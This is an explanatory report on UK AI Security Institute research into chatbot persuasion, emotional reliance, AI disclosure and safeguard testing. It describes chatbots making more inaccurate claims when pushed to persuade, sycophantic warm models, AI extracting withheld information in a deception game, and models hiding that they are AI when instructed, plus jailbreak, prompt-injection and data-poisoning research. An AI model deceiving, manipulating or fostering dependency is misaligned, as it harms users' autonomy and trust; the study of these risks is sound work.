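# UK AI Security Institute research on persuasion, emotional reliance and safeguards

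## The institute and its 2025 research agenda

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff study the risks of advanced AI, test leading models before and after release, and brief ministers and allied governments on the results. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that had started work that April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies. The institute was part of the science department until July 2026, when ministers broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as announced in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In mid-2026 the institute reported funding of £66m a year and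 more than 100 technical staff.

AISI is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. It needs that goodwill most for pre-release testing, and much less for experiments on how people respond to chatbots already on the market.

### The change of name

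Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name in a speech on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the accompanying UK government press release, says the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

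Kyle also said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. The institute's dated list of blog posts gives these statements some support, since none of the posts from before the renaming has bias or free speech as its stated subject.

Persuasion and emotional reliance are harder to fit within the remit, because the release gives neither as an example. Kyle did speak of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which gives some basis for including political manipulation. Nothing in the release gives a basis for including a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot. Ten days later, a ministerial statement reproduced by the parliamentary website Parallel Parliament (2025) widened the remit to include risks that might come from the models themselves, as well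 as from malicious people using them.

### Terms the research uses

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on a large amount of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Post-training is further training that turns the model into a usable assistant or adapts it to a particular aim, such as refusing dangerous requests. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email or running code.

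Safeguards are technical measures meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking a model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, put a filter in front of it, or monitor accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what those measures are meant to prevent. Prompt injection is an attack that gives an agent an instruction that makes it break its rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the user is a victim who may never see it. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

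Much of the institute's research on people uses randomised controlled trials. Researchers assign participants to conditions by chance, such as using a chatbot or not using one. Because only chance separates the groups, researchers can attribute a later difference in outcome to the condition. These trials can show that a chatbot changed participants' minds, but not how often people encounter such a chatbot in ordinary life, which researchers have to learn by observing use.

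### The agenda as a document

On 6 May 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our Research Agenda*, which it called a snapshot of its priorities. Its two halves are risk research, which examines what advanced AI could do and how to measure it, and solutions research, which builds and tests countermeasures. The three programmes most relevant to this report are Human Influence, Societal Resilience and Safeguard Analysis. The agenda also covers Cyber Misuse, Dual-use Science, Criminal Misuse, Autonomous Systems, Science of Evaluations, Capabilities Post-Training, Control and Alignment.

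The institute expects its findings to have an effect in three ways. Under "state awareness" it briefs decision-makers, first in the UK and US governments and among national security partners. Under "international protocols" it turns findings into standards and best practice, and tries to persuade developers and other countries to adopt them. As an "independent technical partner to labs" it tests companies' most advanced models and reports the weaknesses to them. None of this work requires a public paper, and the briefings and model testing can be done entirely in private.

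Because the work is sensitive, AISI wrote, "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". The agenda gives no details of Dual-use Science and labels each list of planned studies as a sample. Outsiders can therefore check whether a listed study was published, but they cannot conclude that work was not done because nothing was published about it.

### Human Influence

The AI Security Institute framed the problem as one in which people delegate more decisions to AI systems, and those systems may become able to manipulate them openly or steer them without their noticing. Individuals would lose autonomy, and the effect across a large population could be social instability, which is why the subject falls within a security body's remit.

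The team's main method is the laboratory study with human participants, aimed at three dangers:

- overt persuasion, deception and manipulation, meaning deliberate attempts to reduce someone's freedom of thought or action;
- one-sided emotional bonds with an AI system or virtual character, which leave the user open to manipulation;
- imperceptible influence on thoughts, feelings or behaviour, for commercial or political ends.

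It also runs surveys. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

The team planned to study the persuasive power of multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. It would also test models for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, which it considered necessary for deception. It planned to examine whether long contact with relationship-seeking AI, which presents itself as a social partner, could lead to manipulation of people's preferences or behaviour, and whether a model's advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. A game in which players try to detect deception, with humans and AI on both sides, had already been designed.

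This list covers imperceptible influence the least. The persuasion and companionship plans each include a variable to change and an outcome to measure, but no planned study is specifically about subtle commercial or political steering.

### Societal Resilience

The AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team was new in 2025. The institute wrote that it was unclear how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast adoption would be and how well the country would cope. The team planned to gather data on use, add interviews, case studies and field observation, and model large-scale risks such as overreliance, market disruption caused by interacting agents, and job disruption.

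In July 2025 the team narrowed its focus to four priorities, set out in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*: overreliance on AI for critical tasks, such as running energy grids; emotional dependence, especially among young and vulnerable people; fraud and crime; and instability in the financial system. A Challenge Fund would pay outside researchers to work on the same questions. Two teams are therefore responsible for emotional dependence, one for studying it in experiments and the other for tracking it in the real world.

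The most substantial observational study so far, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), uses publicly available tools as evidence of what agents do. Agents act through tools, which are small functions that read a calendar, query a database or click a mouse. Developers commonly publish them in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in packages called MCP servers. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates and entries that were not real servers. These held 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

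A language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The model also separated narrow tools, tied to one service, from general-purpose ones such as a web browser, and matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the perception, reasoning or action label 81% of the time. On the narrow or general-purpose label, six checkers agreed 72% of the time, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance. To estimate use, Stein took download counts from two public software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

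The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. Over the full 16 months, the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65%, and the general-purpose share rose from 41% to 50%. Software development accounts for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. Stein found signs that AI had helped write 6% of new servers at the start of 2025 and 62% by February 2026.

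The exact percentages are based on downloads and should not be read as shares of what agents do, because nobody counted how agents used the tools after installation. The figures leave out private copies, remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors inside consumer chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. The calculation also treats one installation as one use of every tool in the package, so a popular package full of action tools shifts the total even if its users call only one of them. The direction of the shift is still believable, since the shift is stronger among tools from registered companies (21% to 71%).

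The paper's results section gives the United States' share of downloads with a known location as about half, but its conclusion gives 57%. The registry used for the figure is also skewed towards Western users. Stein reports that high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the general pattern would predict, but that pattern explains about 3% of the variation between occupations, so exceptions to it mean little. The rise in payment servers is better evidence on finance. The monitor was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England.

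A record that an agent has a browser does not show what the agent does with it. Stein also accepts that observers will learn less from counting tools as general-purpose tools spread, and nothing useful once agents build their own tools as they need them.

*AI and the future of work*, a smaller study published in February 2026, came from the institute's research arm for the government's new Future of Work Unit. It relates to the labour-market part of the agenda, though it was an experiment and did not observe people in their actual jobs. Researchers recruited 500 people online, set them four types of work-like task, and gave a random group access to a language model from early 2025. People with the model scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute. The difference in time taken was not statistically significant.

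The averages conceal differences between tasks. The model raised quality by 22% on a monitoring task and 23% on a technical drafting task, without saving time on either. It cut the time spent interpreting information for others by 42% without changing quality. It made no detectable difference to planning and prioritising work, which called for open-ended proposals. The 500 participants were spread over four tasks and two groups, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected, and the AI Security Institute calls the results preliminary.

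### Safeguard Analysis

Safeguard Analysis, on the solutions side of the agenda, deals with the two forms of hostile use that the AI Security Institute expects. People may use a model's abilities to cause large-scale harm, or they may attack a deployed system to steal data or damage what it is connected to. Being able to act on the open web makes an agent more useful to its owner, but also to anyone who hijacks it.

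The team tests safeguards by attacking them, sometimes with automated methods and sometimes by hand, using in-house jailbreaking specialists. Its targets include models trained to refuse, the filters around them, services that let customers retrain a company's model, and "unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a model. The team had already tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system, and published AgentHarm, a test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks. It also writes guidance for developers on evaluating their own safeguards.

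The team planned more realistic tests that would also measure what a safeguard costs and how much it annoys legitimate users, since a filter that blocks everything is secure but useless. It also wanted better defences against prompt injection and against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were harder to protect because users can retrain them to stop refusing requests. AISI left open whether a feasible solution exists.

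The institute planned two projects involving outsiders: a public bounty challenge on hijacking AI agents, and "human jailbreaking studies" on how a person's background, training and collaboration with others affect their ability to break a model's safeguards. A government needs to know how many people could break a safeguard, as well as whether specialists can.

### From plan to publication

The table compares the main plans with what AISI later released. Blog post dates come from AISI's list as of 26 October 2026.

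| Plan in the 2025 agenda | What followed |
|---|---|
| Measure AI's power to change opinions | Persuasion study in *Science*, December 2025 |
| Test relationship-seeking AI and personal advice | Longitudinal trials; not on the blog list |
| Run the deception game | Not on the blog list |
| Track how people and organisations use AI | Stein's count of agent tools, March 2026 |
| Study risks from changes in the labour market | Productivity pilot, February 2026 |
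| Build stronger attacks on safeguards | Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, February 2026 |
| Investigate data poisoning | Study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, October 2025 |
| Find ways to limit misuse of open-weight models | Review of methods, August 2025; test of data filtering in biological models, October 2026 |
| Hold a public challenge on agent hijacking | Not on the blog list |
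| Run human jailbreaking studies | Not on the blog list |

A gap in the right-hand column is weak evidence that a study never appeared, because the blog omits some of the institute's papers, including those on the advice and companionship trials. The most important gap for judging safeguards is the human jailbreaking studies. Without them, the listed posts contain much more information about what expert and automated attackers can do than about what an ordinary determined person can do.

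## Experiments on political persuasion, political knowledge and deception

The largest study from the Human Influence programme is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 language models argue with UK adults about politics and measured the effect on the adults' opinions. The researchers work at AISI and at universities including Oxford, the London School of Economics and MIT.

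### How the persuasion experiments worked

The team ran three survey experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The team preregistered all three, putting its plans on public record in advance. Each participant received a statement of opinion on a political issue, rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and wrote a short explanation. The statements covered 707 issues, ranging from healthcare to national security, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions.

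Participants in the treatment group then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. They had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns, or nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again.

The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average final rating in the control group, in percentage points (points on the 0 to 100 scale). The first ratings only make the estimate more precise. It is easy to mistake the effect for a before-and-after change. Stafford initially described it that way in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter post from December 2025, and added a correction after Tappin explained the method.

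Hackenburg and colleagues reported 76,977 participants in their July 2025 preprint. The accepted manuscript keeps that number but adds that the Prolific accounts belong to 42,357 different people, so the average person took part 1.8 times. Participants were still randomly assigned to a condition each time, so the comparisons hold, but they rest on fewer than 76,977 people.

### What made a model more persuasive

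The table gives the main results from the accepted manuscript.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Chat instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26 (not significant) | not stated |
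| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.34 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was more persuasive than a written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The 41% figure does not match its baseline, since adding 2.94 to 6.1 is a 48% increase, but the advantage is large on either calculation.

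The effect of compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training, differed between open and commercial models. Among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among commercial models it added 0.32 (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), so there was no reliable trend. Each company does its own undisclosed post-training, which seems to matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.76 points) beat GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used more than five times as much training compute as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 more than twelve times as much.

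It also beat its August 2024 version by more than the 3.19 points the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. This comparison assumes that OpenAI changed only the post-training between the two versions, which outsiders cannot check.

The team then tried two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It did not reliably make the models more persuasive. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

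With the reward model choosing among its drafts, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build a highly persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That conclusion seems a little hasty. An 8B model can run on a laptop, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. A propagandist would need similar access and data, or some substitute for them.

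Personalisation did little. The team put participants' views and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on data that included demographic and political details, and gave the same details to the reward model. None of these added more than one point. (Whether personalisation makes people likelier to follow advice is a separate question, which the institute's advice trials take up.)

The model's instructions for the conversation mattered more. The team tested eight prompts, including storytelling, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's views first). The most persuasive prompt told the model to use facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt.

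A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The follow-up did not cover the later, more persuasive set-ups.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these results to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model also increased the number of claims, especially where it most increased persuasion. Overall, information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

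However, the team randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A model told to present evidence may also write more or sound more confident, and any of these could account for the persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across prompts is 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

Later evidence makes the explanation look less general. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments at Yale with 19,145 participants and seven newer models, on the US minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. The information prompt, which the first experiment reused word for word, gave no overall advantage in either experiment. They measured persuasion as the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. With the prompt, this effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0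 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 17.1 to 12.7 for GPT-4.1. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the prompt, but by less than the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing explicit sources and numbers was almost unrelated to changes of opinion, while urging people to act, such as by signing a petition, was strongly associated with them. These ratings are exploratory, since a chatbot may urge action when the person already seems to agree, and the study covered only two issues, compared with 707 in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that the information prompt helped OpenAI's then-newest models most, and OpenAI's next models did worse with it. It would therefore be unwise to assume that chatbots are always more persuasive when they give more facts.

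### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of claims as accurate (above 50).

Accuracy fell in many of the conditions where persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than its August 2024 predecessor. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. However, among the open models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

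Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the AI model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, against 9.4 across all conditions, and about 26 among people who initially disagreed. According to the preprint, the chatbot made an average of 22.1 claims in each of these conversations, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate. (The figures in the accepted manuscript are 22.5 claims and 30.0% for the most persuasive conversations, or nearly 6.8 inaccurate claims.) Most of the increase in inaccurate claims came from the number of claims, which roughly quadrupled, while the error rate less than doubled.

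This does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the team told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the team controlled for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the errors are a by-product, since a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones.

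The by-product explanation is plausible, but the fabrication test is weak evidence for it. The instruction to lie raised the error rate by only 2.5 points, so it barely changed what participants read.

### From a survey to an election

All of these participants were paid to take part. Those in the UK study could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and most stayed longer, which suggests some interest, but they had already set time aside for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the most important limit on their results, because it is unclear whether people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot. They worry less about the sample being unrepresentative, since weighting it to match the UK population by age, sex and education made no material difference.

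The persuasion experiments were debates, which may not reflect how people ordinarily use chatbots for politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political turns. A slanted answer to a practical question is therefore probably a more realistic route to influence than a debate.

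Opinions on issues are also easier to change than support for candidates. The companion study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* alongside the *Science* paper, tested chatbots on more than 5,800 people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Lisa Argyle notes that both studies found shifts of roughly 10 points on issues, while effects on support for candidates were several points smaller and less consistent. Another commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, puts the effect on support for candidates at around 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained after a month.

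*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the US experiment, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where party loyalty mattered less, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. A local referendum therefore looks more open to chatbot persuasion than a presidential race, but even there, points on a rating scale cannot be converted directly into votes.

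These effects may still be large for political campaigning. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign videos. On immigration, the chatbots moved 20.3% of people to their side and the video moved 13.5%. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6% and 5.9%, but a technical fault had blanked out the video, so the 5.9% is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. The comparison also somewhat favours the chatbots, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and a typical chat ran to seven turns.

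The newest models in the *Science* study date from early 2025, and the newest in Chen and colleagues' study from that autumn, so neither measures the size of the effect for the models people use now. Chen and colleagues show that newer models were still persuasive in late 2025 and that the ranking of models was fairly stable, with Claude models first and Grok usually last.

### Should persuasion by information be welcome?

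Stafford thinks the findings are good news. If chatbots persuade by giving evidence and arguments, and psychological tricks and personal targeting add little, then people are responding to reasons. He expects opposing sides to use chatbots against each other, and compares the technology to books, which people have filled with lies for centuries without losing the ability to reason.

David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots' claims are not necessarily accurate, and that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot arguing for a predetermined side could give 20 true facts, leave out the 20 that point the other way, and still get a perfect score from the fact-checking in the *Science* study.

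Stafford acknowledges the accuracy problem and likens it to the philosophical definition of bullshit, speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. He expects people to learn to distrust models that mislead them. The experiments show little sign of this within a single conversation, since some of the least accurate set-ups were among the most persuasive. A one-off chat cannot show whether trust would decline over months of use. Stafford's optimism depends on people finding out that a claim was false, and most will not check.

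### Chatbots and voters' knowledge

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines a more common case, a chatbot with no instructions to persuade anyone. The team first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots at all, 32% had used one to research politics or current affairs before the election, which the team equates to 13% of eligible voters. When asked about their sources of political information, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television. The 13% is therefore best read as an upper figure, and the team itself writes "as many as".

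The team then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. For the research, some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20. Both groups also moved somewhat towards progressive positions on the topics they had researched.

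Luettgau and colleagues' phrase "the same extent" is slightly stronger than the statistics allow. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13, while the effect of doing research at all was 0.26. The difference could therefore still be half as large as the benefit of research. The usual rule for establishing equivalence requires the whole interval to fall within a range of differences too small to matter. The team had defined such a range, but the interval extends beyond it on both sides.

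In a second trial, with 1,711 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o to be either persuasive or sycophantic, that is, to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result differs from those in *Science*. Luettgau and colleagues mainly tested belief in factual statements, and their persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side. This would have pushed some participants towards the truth and others away from it, and those effects could largely cancel out in the pooled average.

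AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is fair for ordinary chatbots answering factual questions in 2024 and 2025. But the trial did not include models with a strong political slant, and it compared chatbots with a kind of web search that is disappearing as search engines put AI summaries above their results.

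### The deception game

The 2025 agenda mentioned a game for testing deception. The only public account of its results is a short talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025). Gausen said that 16,000 people had played games in which they had a reason to withhold information from their partner if that partner was an AI, and described AI systems as "superhuman" at getting that information from them.

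The talk does not include the models' names or any scores for the AI systems and the human players they beat. It is also unclear how much of the result is deception, which Gausen defines as deliberately and strategically misinforming someone, because a player could extract a secret by lying about being human or simply by being good company. Gausen's figure for persuasion by frontier models is 12 to 16 points, but the *Science* study's averages for the four models in its last experiment range from 8.6 to 11.8, and only its most persuasive combinations come near 16. This difference is a reason to wait for a paper before relying on the result of the game.

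The closest published work is AISI's *RealityTest*, which measures whether models disclose that they are AI. Researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine, and collected 3,152 questions. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked whether their conversation partner was married, or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether it would provide one.

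The researchers put these questions to 17 text models and six speech models in realistic scenarios. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%. A fraudster would therefore need very little skill to make most of these models hide that they are AI, though the benchmark does not measure whether anyone would believe them.

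## Longitudinal trials of personal advice and AI companionship

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Over the previous year, a third of them had gone to an AI for company, social contact or emotional support. Weekly users made up 8% of the sample and daily users 4%. Most users (68%) turned to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, while only 5% used a product designed for companionship.

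The national figures may be somewhat lower. The participants came from Prolific, the website that also supplied participants for the persuasion experiments, and heavy users of AI were much more likely than others to have used it for company or support. The survey question was also broad enough to include someone who had once asked ChatGPT how to cope with a bad week.

### How the companionship trial worked

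Kirk and colleagues then enrolled the same people in a month-long trial, one of the studies of relationship-seeking AI planned in the 2025 agenda. They used a steering vector to vary how much a chatbot behaved like a friend, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's numbers at one layer while it is running. Adding the vector pushes the replies towards a particular behaviour, and subtracting it pushes them the other way. Researchers control the strength of the push by multiplying the vector by a number, λ.

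To find the vector, the team used language models to generate about 16,000 training and test examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. Relationship-seeking replies might include humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure or claims of lived experience. Training adjusted the vector so that, compared with the unaltered model, adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the relationship-avoiding reply less probable, while subtracting it did the reverse. The team applied the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

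The trial used five versions of this model, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero, the model behaves normally. Positive values make it warm and sociable, and negative values make it cold and formal.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a model out of following it. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points. That test used steering settings of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so the trial's models may have been less stable.

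In a calibration study, 297 people found the model steadily warmer as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its scores on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at the coldest setting tested to 88.6% at the warmest. The trial therefore cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of being agreed with.

Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised the subject (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session.

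A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were randomly assigned to the version they talked to within each study, but not to the study itself, so differences between the two groups may have causes other than the extra conversations.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler, for example, can keep wanting to play without enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about whether participants felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

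The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average advantage of warm versions, in points | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.40 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.22 (not significant) | Advantage did not change reliably |
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.04 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.34 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
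| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.83 | Compared at the end, adjusting for answers at the start |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to want relationship-seeking AI more while liking it less. The fall in liking is well supported, but it explains only about half of the narrowing gap in appeal between warm and cold models. The rest came from participants growing to like the cold models more.

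The evidence that participants came to want the AI more over time is weaker. Most of the rise in sadness came in the fourth week, when they were about to lose access for good, so they may have been reacting to the ending rather than growing steadily more attached. Their intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence, because it was higher after a month with a warm model, while a single session with one made no detectable difference a month later.

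The team also tested attachment by telling participants that the servers would be shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did it. The moderately warm version drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, and the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. The behavioural test therefore only partly supports what participants said about their feelings.

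Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting of 0.5. They were lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because people are put off when a machine is very emotional or claims to have lived a life.

To compare commercial chatbots, the team had GPT-4.1 rate relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale. Ratings rose by almost one point a year, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. This is about midway between the unaltered Llama and the dose with the greatest impact, although Kirk and colleagues describe it as closest to that dose.

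### Signs of dependency and effects on well-being

Over the month, 23.0% of participants came to like the model less but want it more, and Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of dependency forming. Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. The remaining 13.8% came to like the model more without wanting it more.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the team classified people by the direction of their trends. A slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness would be enough to count, so the 23.0% is not a rate of addiction.

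Warm models raised the share of people showing the pattern by about 4 percentage points compared with cold ones. The number needed to harm was 23, meaning that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The increase was about 9 points, and the number needed to harm 11, when the team compared warm models discussing emotional matters with cold models discussing policy. Most of the people who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a cold model too.

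Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold models, but this advantage shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to longer-term emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any real effect is likely to be very small. Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, did not differ reliably either.

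People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group seemed to have improved and the emotional group to have stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may take up time people could have used better, rather than harm them directly. That is possible, but it relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which was not randomised. No randomised group went without a chatbot, so the trial is much better evidence about warmth than about whether chatting to an AI is good for people.

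The largest effects were on how people thought about AI. Warm models moved participants 14.48 points towards seeing their chatbot as a friend, although on average they still saw it more as a tool. These models also increased belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.93 points, an effect that did not appear after a single session.

The participants were ordinary adults having short conversations with a fairly small model from 2024. Lawsuits over users' deaths involve vulnerable people, whom researchers could not ethically expose to the same experiment. An average effect near zero in the general population does not rule out serious harm to a few people.

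### Following a chatbot's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied a more common use of AI, asking for personal advice. They recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report whether they had followed the advice and to repeat well-being questionnaires.

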